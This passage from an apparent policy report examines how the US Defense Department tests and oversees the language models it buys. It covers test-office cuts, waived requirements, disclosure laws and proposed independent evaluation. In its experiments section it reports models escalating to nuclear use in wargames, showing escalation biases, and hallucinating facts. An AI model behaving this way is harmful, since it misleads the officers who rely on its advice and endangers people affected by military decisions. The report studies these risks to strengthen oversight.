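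DOT&E also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Even so, it now has nearly four programmes for each authorised post, up from three. Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, some outside their expertise. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of such programmes.

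These figures don't show that language models now get less testing. DOT&E mainly oversees weapons, and its manual already excluded generative AI, so chatbots may have received little testing even before the cuts. But because DOT&E wrote the manual, it would presumably have to write the missing procedures too, and it now has about half the civilian posts it had when it promised those procedures.

The CDAO, the office that buys the models, also oversees their responsible use. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported GAO's finding that the part of the Defense Department responsible for this oversight had filled only 3 of 10 authorised posts by February 2026. The department then had 378 recorded uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Since August 2025 the CDAO has answered to Emil Michael, who is also in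 charge of removing barriers to AI. Its staff therefore have to judge whether products are used responsibly while they and their superiors are under orders to deliver those products quickly. DOT&E's director is better placed to raise problems, because the law requires the director to report to the defense secretary and to Congress.

### Khlaaf's objection and the case for speed

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected when the department awarded contracts to four AI developers in July 2025. She said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the department had spent on the contracts, and that the models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military work. She saw the halving of the test office as part of the same trend.

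An unnamed defence official said the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" of the models during the prototype work, but declined to give details. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the department's first AI centre, told DefenseScoop that the official should simply have said the department would work with the companies on testing. Shanahan was happy for staff to experiment, but thought operational use required both the companies' test results and the government's ability to run its own tests.

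The timing of the awards is weak evidence of careless deployment, because a prototype agreement is meant for trying things out and Khlaaf accepts that some experimental projects need no formal tests. Her criticism applies more strongly to Claude, which was already running on classified networks by then. Anthropic answered that it does "rigorous safety testing" and holds an international certificate for managing AI responsibly. That certificate covers a company's processes, so it doesn't show how often Claude is wrong about military matters.

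Hegseth's January memo, published by the Department of War, lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that officials must eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 and the test manual are department policy, so the board might be able to waive them, though it is unclear whether it has. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

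The reasoning is that a model can't help anyone while it is held up in testing, and that a few days with real users may reveal more than months in a laboratory. The memo calls for "continuous field experimentation", with feedback within days, and for funding the projects that staff use most and that make the most difference to their work. This should work well for office tasks, where users can recognize a bad summary. It works less well for mistakes that users can't see, such as a plausible but wrong location, and heavy use doesn't show that a tool is accurate.

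Stanley (2026), who heads the CDAO, told Congress in May that the campaign against Iran was proving the power of AI, and that the question was no longer "whether it works" but how to spread it to three million people. The campaign shows that the department could attack many targets quickly, but not how many of those targets were correct. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days. If 1% had hit the wrong place, for whatever reason, that would have been 130 strikes.

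Kane and Chaudhry agree with Hegseth that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal. But they object that the number of approved suppliers for the most secret networks grew from one to eight without matching growth in the staff and facilities needed to evaluate their models. They add that hurried tests can slow adoption, because troops come to distrust and stop using a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified. GAO similarly argued in December 2025 that the department could get weapons sooner by testing in short, repeated cycles, as leading companies do.

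Whether a month is enough depends on the job. If a model answers n test questions without a mistake, testers can be 95% confident that:

true error rate < about 3 ÷ n

To show that a model is wrong less than once in a thousand answers, testers need to ask it about 3,000 questions and find no mistakes. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each answer, that takes 500 hours, which three people could manage within Hegseth's 30-day limit. Testing fifty different tasks to the same standard would take 25,000 hours, or about 150 people for the same month. Thirty days is enough to test a model for one well-defined task, but far too little to test everything staff might ask of it.

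### Experiments on public models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. Each turn, they chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95%). No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence.

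The result is a good reason not to let these models make such decisions, but nobody has proposed letting them. A staff officer asking a model for three possible responses to a blockade is very different from a game in which the model plays the president. The game also had no human players for comparison, and a model may treat an obvious fiction less seriously than a real crisis. Outsiders don't know how Anthropic's changes to Claude Gov affected how readily it recommends force, so the government versions could do so more or less readily than the models in the game.

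Benjamin Jensen and colleagues came closer to testing a planning aid in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025). They gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios and recorded which course of action each model recommended. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B favoured escalation more than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The models also tended to recommend more restraint when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain.

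The advice that staff officers get may therefore change when a military replaces its supplier, as the department did in 2026. The benchmark can't show which advice is better, because most scenarios have no correct answer. All seven models are now old, but the department could run the same scenarios on its current models in a few hours and compare the answers.

Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark of hallucination, which means stating invented information as fact. They report that models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions, and made up answers about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. They call these frontier models, but HalluLens also tested small open-weight ones, so the top of the range probably doesn't describe the models that the department buys. The models also had to answer from memory. A government version that retrieves documents should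 do much better when its library contains the right document, though it could still misread the document or invent missing details.

Results from public models are most useful for judging Gemini for Government, because Google says it runs the same models as the commercial product, and least useful for Claude Gov, which Anthropic has openly altered. None of these experiments included a person who relied on the model's answer. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) warn that operators who are supposed to verify a target independently may accept the computer's suggestion too readily. To measure that risk, testers would have to give operators some wrong suggestions and count how many they catch.

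### What developers and the law disclose

Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card, with each major public model. No developer is known to have published one for a government version. Developers' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, set out what a company will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. The public model that a government version is based on has normally been through this process. But the frameworks concentrate on extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and don't cover whether a model can be trusted with a supply plan or a list of targets.

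Several laws require developers or the department to disclose more, but few of them reach a military chatbot.

| Law | What it requires | Does it reach military versions? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union AI Act | Documentation of general-purpose models, and risk assessment for the most powerful | Not systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | In part |
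| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Broadly similar duties | Probably in part |
| US defence act for fiscal 2024 | The department tells Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09 | Only weapons |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | The department reports yearly to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons | Only weapons |
| US defence act for fiscal 2026 | A department team writes frameworks for assessing AI models | Yes, but the department decides the details |

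The European exemption covers a system only while it is used solely for military purposes. If Mistral sells a model to French companies and a tuned version to the army, the company still has to document the civilian model, but the army's system is exempt.

California's law has no general exemption for military customers. However, the catastrophic risks it covers do not include lawful activity by the federal government, and developers may black out passages to protect national security. It is unclear whether Claude Gov would count as a "substantially modified" model that needs its own report. Even a full report would cover catastrophic risk, not accuracy in military work. New York amended its law to follow California's closely, so it probably has much the same gaps.

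Congress has not consistently pushed for more testing. In 2025, Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that the defence bill then under discussion would roll back tests of whether contractors' products work as promised.

The Freedom of Information Act, under which The Intercept obtained the developers' contracts, lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. The process is slow, and agencies can withhold classified information and companies' confidential business information. The act also covers only records that the government holds. If a developer tested its own model and described the results to officials at a meeting, there may be no government record to request.

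Members of Congress can ask for more information, although Toh and Ayoub argue that even basic facts about which systems the department is adopting, and how safe they are, often don't reach them. Requests that a Senate committee attached to defence bills led to both of GAO's 2026 reviews. But the committee asked for the review of responsible AI in 2024, and developers had replaced their models several times by the time GAO published it in October 2026. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI, so the department had evidently not completed all of them voluntarily.

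### Proposed remedies

President Trump's June memorandum requires AI in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry object that it names no office to ensure this and directs no money to the work. That is slightly too harsh, because the memorandum told the defense secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI by early October. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. But it doesn't make any one office responsible for testing each new model. Officials will publish the testing methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn what they are.

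The previous administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing. Under Trump's memorandum, the national security agencies test the models themselves and write the standards into contracts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. In-house testers can use classified data and realistic missions, which a civilian body might not be able to use, but they also work for the organisations that want the model.

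Independent evaluators with security clearances could combine the two advantages. They would test the installed version with questions that neither the supplier nor the office buying it had seen, and could report to DOT&E or directly to Congress. However, few people have both a clearance and the necessary skills, and developers pay them far more than the government does. Testing would also cause delay, which the department could reduce by releasing a new model for paperwork at once and keeping it out of targeting until the evaluators had finished. Khlaaf would probably reply that the line between paperwork and targeting is unreliable, since she points out that small errors in administrative work can build up and reach the people who make operational decisions.

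Evaluators would also need enough access to the models. Shanahan said the government could do much more if it had the models' weights, but Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share them. A model on a classified network already has a copy on government-only servers. A contract could let cleared testers examine that copy in place without giving the department the right to remove or modify it. Developers might still refuse, because someone who studies the weights closely could learn how to build a competing model.

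Congress could also extend its yearly report on autonomous weapons to language models that help to choose targets or plan attacks. A useful report would list each model in use, who tested it and for which tasks, what serious errors users had found, and which testing rules the Barrier Removal Board had waived. Officials would object that a list of weaknesses would help an enemy, which is a reasonable concern about error rates on particular tasks. EdgeRunner AI withheld its military model's absolute scores for the same reason. But an enemy would learn very little from knowing that an independent team tested a model before the military used it for targeting, so the department could publish that and give Congress the scores in secret.
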